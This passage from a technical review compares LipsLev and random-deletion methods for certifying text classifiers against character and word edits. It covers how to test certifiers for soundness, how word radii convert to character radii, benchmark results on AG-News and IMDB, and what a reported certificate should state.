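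Training is slower with the Euclidean norm because every pass must compute how much each slice of the kernel can stretch a vector. With four layers, a pass took 0.074 seconds, compared with 0.0019 seconds for either of the other norms. The extra time disappears once the divisions are part of the weights.

### Testing an implementation

A mistake in the proof or the program can produce certificates that look normal but are false. Exhaustively checking every text one edit away tests for this directly, because a certificate is false if any of these neighbours gets a different label from the certified text. In every row of the main table, LipsLev certifies no more texts than the exhaustive check finds robust. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because totals can hide a false certificate for an individual text. A stronger test would be to check each certified text separately, starting with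 those whose margin is barely large enough.

Comparing labels can still miss an incorrect constant. If G is slightly too small, most certified texts will keep their labels anyway because the bound is so loose. A more sensitive test compares each neighbour's change in margin with G. In the earlier "ababbaba" example, this test reveals the error even if the label stays the same.

At larger radii an exhaustive check is impractical, so the tester has to run an attack such as Charmer within the certified radius. One success disproves the certificate, but a failed attack proves little because it may have missed an edit that works. At one edit, Charmer came within 0.2 percentage points of the exhaustive result in every row, but nobody knows how much it misses at two edits. Other attacks have missed a great deal. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues trained an SST network to resist an attack called HotFlip.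 With up to three typing errors, the network's accuracy was 74.9% under HotFlip but only 25.8% under an exhaustive check. In one sentence, changing "seen" to "sern" reversed the network's answer, and HotFlip did not find that change.

A tester can also use networks with known weaknesses. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides networks with hidden counterexamples, inputs that a correct verifier must never declare safe. It revealed bugs in three well-established verifiers. A similar collection for edit distance could include the "ababbaba" network.

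Some errors are too small for such tests to find reliably. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a program that underestimated one layer's constant by about 6% because of a bug in its implementation of the power method, a common way to estimate how far a matrix can stretch a vector. Even without a bug, the power method approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. This matters for LipsLev under the Euclidean norm if a program uses the power method. The other two norms need only sums of absolute values.

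Floating-point rounding can also invalidate a certificate when the margin is barely large enough. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) solves this for networks with fixed-size inputs by subtracting a proven bound on the rounding error from the margin before certifying.

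## Choosing between the two methods

The published radii for the two methods are not directly comparable, because the text studies of random deletion count edits in words and LipsLev counts them in characters. The papers give no conversion, so the one below is original. The reader can check it case by case.

### From words to characters

Split a text into words at white space and make one character edit. The edit changes at most two words.

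| Character edit | Example | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| Add, remove or change a letter in a word | "money" to "m0ney" | 1 |
| Type a space inside a word | "money" to "mon ey" | 2 (one word replaced, one added) |
| Overwrite a letter inside a word with a space | "money" to "mo ey" | 2 (one word replaced, one added) |
| Remove or overwrite the only space between two words | "free money" to "freemoney" | 2 (one word replaced, one removed) |
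| Add or remove a repeated space | two spaces to one | 0 |

Every other single edit, such as deleting a one-letter word, changes at most one word. By the triangle inequality, k character edits cause at most 2k word edits, so a radius of r words covers at least floor(r/2) character edits of any kind. The factor of 2 is necessary because an attacker who types a space into each of k different words can cause 2k word edits.

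If the attacker doesn't change white space, each character edit changes at most one word, so a radius of r words covers at least r character edits. It often covers many more, since any number of character edits in the same word count as one word edit.

The conversion works only if the classifier ignores repeated spaces. Doubling a space leaves the words unchanged, but it might change the output of a classifier that reads the raw string. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem in *AdaptDel* by splitting the text at white space, deleting words and joining the rest into a new string, so the original spacing should never reach the model.

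The conversion does not work in the other direction, from characters to words, because words can be of any length and so no character radius covers every one-word edit. Inserting "not" takes four character edits, including the space. Inserting a ten-letter word takes eleven, one more than the largest radius for which Abad Rocamora and colleagues report results.

For random deletion, deleting words is probably better than deleting characters, even for certifying against character edits. Huang and colleagues note in *CERT-ED* that the method could also produce character certificates directly, just by splitting the text into characters instead of words. But one character edit amounts to at most two word edits, so a word deletion rate of 80% gives the same bound against one character edit as a character deletion rate of 64% (0.8² = 0.64). At those rates, a five-letter word survives intact in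 20% of copies with word deletion and in 0.6% with character deletion.

### The two methods on AG-News and IMDB

Both groups tested their methods on AG-News and IMDB. The table shows results for random deletion at the rates *CERT-ED* recommends, 80% for AG-News and 90% for IMDB. For LipsLev, it shows results for the norm with the highest clean accuracy on each dataset. All times are for an A100 graphics card, and the random deletion times are for a 90% rate.

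| | Random deletion with RoBERTa | LipsLev |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Valid with at least 95% probability | Deterministic, but the published proof fails for some insertions and deletions |
| Access to the model | Outputs only | Weights |
| Supported models | Any classifier | Convolutional networks that read characters |
| Runs per text | 5,000 | 1 |
| Seconds per text, AG-News / IMDB | 2.4 / 3.3 | 0.0097 / 0.0047 |
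| Clean accuracy, AG-News / IMDB | 93.33% / 88.26% | 74.80% / 74.57% |
| Median certified radius, both datasets | 2 words | 0 characters |
| Correct and certified against any one character edit, AG-News / IMDB | At least 50% / at least 50% | 38.80% / 31.37% |

The figures of at least 50% come from the median radius of 2 words, which covers any single character edit. They depend on how the median treats misclassified texts, because a classifier can be wrong and still have a large radius. *AdaptDel* gives every misclassified text a radius of 0. *CERT-ED* does not state a rule, but one of its results implies the same one. At a deletion rate of 99%, about 68% of the copies of an average AG-News item are empty, and the base classifier gives every empty copy the same label, so that label wins by enough for a radius of more than ten words. Yet the reported median is 0, with an accuracy of 25%, which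 makes sense only if the misclassified three quarters of texts count as 0.

The true share for AG-News is probably well above half. Zargarbashi and colleagues ran the same certificate on that dataset, and 75.2% of texts were classified correctly and certified at two words. The share was 38.2% at four words, which covers any two character edits. LipsLev's figure for two character edits is 13.93%.

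Higher clean accuracy does not explain the whole difference. At a 99% deletion rate on IMDB, RoBERTa's clean accuracy falls to 68.02%, below the LipsLev network's in the table. RoBERTa's median radius is 6 words at that rate, so at least half of the reviews are correctly classified and certified against any three character edits. The LipsLev network certifies 5.90% of reviews against any two character edits.

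LipsLev is about 240 times faster than random deletion on AG-News and 700 times faster on IMDB, partly because its network is much smaller than RoBERTa. To certify a million short news items a day, a service would need about 27 A100 cards running continuously with random deletion, but only one card running for less than three hours with LipsLev.

Training time matters less. Based on the training times in *CERT-ED*, fine-tuning RoBERTa on AG-News took about 6.4 hours with a 90% deletion rate and 9.3 hours without deletion.

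Random deletion also works with a model that the user can reach only through a paid interface, but each certificate takes 5,000 calls. The method may not certify much if the owner has not trained the model on shortened texts.

### What the comparison leaves open

These results compare a large pre-trained language model with a one-layer network trained from scratch. They show what a user can get from each published system, but not which certificate would be better if both were applied to the same network.

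The two evaluations also used different test texts. Huang and colleagues used the full test sets of 7,600 AG-News items and 25,000 IMDB reviews, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the first 1,000 texts of each. For AG-News, a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is small compared with the gap. The problem is more serious for IMDB, because the first 1,000 reviews probably nearly all have the same label.

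The two certificates also cover different characters. LipsLev converts capital letters to lower case, so changing a letter's case doesn't count as an edit and has no effect. Its alphabet contains only characters that occur in the dataset, so a deployed version would need a rule for any other symbol, such as a letter from another script, before its certificate could cover it. The word certificate covers any string without white space.

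**Accuracy lost to the method.** At the recommended rates, random deletion lowers RoBERTa's accuracy by 1.5 points on AG-News and 5.2 points on IMDB. The best evidence for LipsLev is a comparison of SST-2 networks trained with and without the Lipschitz limit. The limit lowered validation accuracy by 20 to 26 points, depending on the norm, and the choice of architecture caused none of that loss.

A rough calculation for AG-News supports the same conclusion. The LipsLev network has the same main dimensions as the network that Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used for interval bounds. Their network had a clean accuracy of 87.6%, even though they trained it for certification. Unprotected RoBERTa reaches 94.84% and LipsLev 74.80%, a gap of 20 points. The simpler architecture explains at most about 7 of those points, and the Lipschitz limit probably explains most of the other 13.

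Random deletion does not always need a large pre-trained model. MalConv is also a convolutional network, and on one malware collection it lost only 2.4 points at a deletion rate of 99.5%. But program files are much longer than news items, so this result does not show that a small character-level network could classify fragments of short texts.

No published study seems to have trained the same network for both methods. In the closest comparison, Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied random deletion to their LipsLev networks. They had not trained those networks on shortened texts, so the test was unfair to random deletion. A fair test would train one copy of the network for each method and then compare certified accuracy against the same character edits.

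### How each group sees the other method

In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that LipsLev does not need smoothing, but object that it works only for convolutional networks and that its accuracy and guarantees are "significantly smaller" than those of randomized smoothing. They did not compare the methods experimentally, and they cite an early workshop version of the LipsLev paper. The published results for the two systems support their judgement, but some of the gap in accuracy comes from AdaptDel's use of RoBERTa.

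Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue for LipsLev because it is the only method in their comparison that covers insertions and deletions and also gives a deterministic answer in a single run. They also call it the only method that can verify more than one edit, but that is true only among deterministic methods, since Huang and colleagues had already certified 128 byte-level edits in *RS-Del*.

The survey *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) discusses LipsLev in a section on language models, which could mislead readers because LipsLev does not cover transformers.

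Certificates for images involve a similar trade-off. Zargarbashi and colleagues list a verification method for ImageNet that needs one run and reaches 35.0% certified accuracy. Randomized smoothing with 2,000 runs reaches 56.08% at the same radius. The two results come from different architectures, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one for text.

### Which method to use

For large files, random deletion of bytes is the better choice, with a deletion rate of about 99.5% as a starting point. LipsLev has no published results on program files. The loss of accuracy varied widely between the two malware collections, so it is worth measuring on your own files first. If the likely attack overwrites one long block, voting over chunks of the file covers far larger changes.

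**Long texts.** AdaptDel with a minimum deletion rate of 95% is a good first choice for texts of several hundred words, which can usually withstand a rate that high or higher. Its mean radius was 11.58 words on Spam-assassin and 9.64 on LUN, within about one word of AdaptDel+'s, and it needs no calibration.

AdaptDel+ may still be worth calibrating if the system has to certify many texts. It took 1.9 seconds per text on Spam-assassin and 2.2 seconds on LUN, compared with 3.3 and 4.8 seconds for a fixed rate of 90%, because it deletes more words, which makes the copies shorter.

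Sentiment classifiers are harder to certify. Raising AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate from 90% to 95% on IMDB increased the mean certified radius from 2.86 to 4.26 words but lowered accuracy from 87.99% to 85.25%.

For short texts, the better method is random deletion of words at a rate between 60% and 80%. At 60%, the median radius was 1 on all five *CERT-ED* datasets, and accuracy was never more than 0.3 points below that of the unprotected model. On AG-News, accuracy was slightly higher than the unprotected model's, at 95.07%. Covering a space typed inside a word takes a radius of 2, which a rate of 80% provides for at least half of the AG-News texts. If the attacker can only substitute words, masking may give a larger radius.

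When latency is tight, LipsLev is the fastest option if its accuracy is acceptable, but random deletion can also need far fewer than 5,000 runs if the required radius is small. At a deletion rate of 80%, a radius of 2 words requires a proven vote share of 86%. A second sample of 100 copies proves this with 95% confidence if at least 92 agree. Together with 100 copies for the prediction, this takes 200 runs. If the votes are unanimous, a second sample of 20 copies is enough. The user must fix the sample sizes in advance, and texts with more divided votes lose their certificates.

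The proxy test by Zargarbashi and colleagues takes 51 runs but limits only the average rate of false approvals. For small radii, a reduced sample is often the better choice because it gives a guarantee for the individual text with a similar amount of computation.

When a probabilistic guarantee is not acceptable, checking every neighbour is the better choice for a single edit in a short text. It gives an exact answer for any deterministic classifier, including a transformer, without special training. For an AG-News item, it takes up to 17 times as many classifier runs as random deletion.

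For more edits, the better choice is a LipsLev network with one convolution layer and the repaired factor, or with the published factor if the attacker can only substitute characters.

Random deletion with a much smaller α is worth considering before accepting LipsLev's lower accuracy. If all 4,000 copies of a file agree at a deletion rate of 99.5%, lowering α from 5% to one in a billion reduces the certified radius from 137 to 136 bytes. If only 90% of the copies agree, lowering α to one in a million reduces the radius by five or six bytes. Few applications need more certainty than that, and random deletion keeps its advantages in accuracy and choice of model.

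### What a reported certificate must state

A reader cannot judge a certified radius without the following details:

- The edit unit, and how the program splits the input into units.
- The set of edits that the certificate covers. If it includes insertions without deletions, or the reverse, the report must also state the direction.
- The value of α, or a statement that the guarantee is deterministic. The report should also say whether α applies to each input or only to an average over inputs.
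- The sample sizes, meaning both the number of random copies per input and the number of test inputs. The report should also say how the researchers chose the test inputs.
- The clean accuracy, both with and without the protection. Any average or median radius needs a note on whether misclassified inputs and abstentions count as 0.
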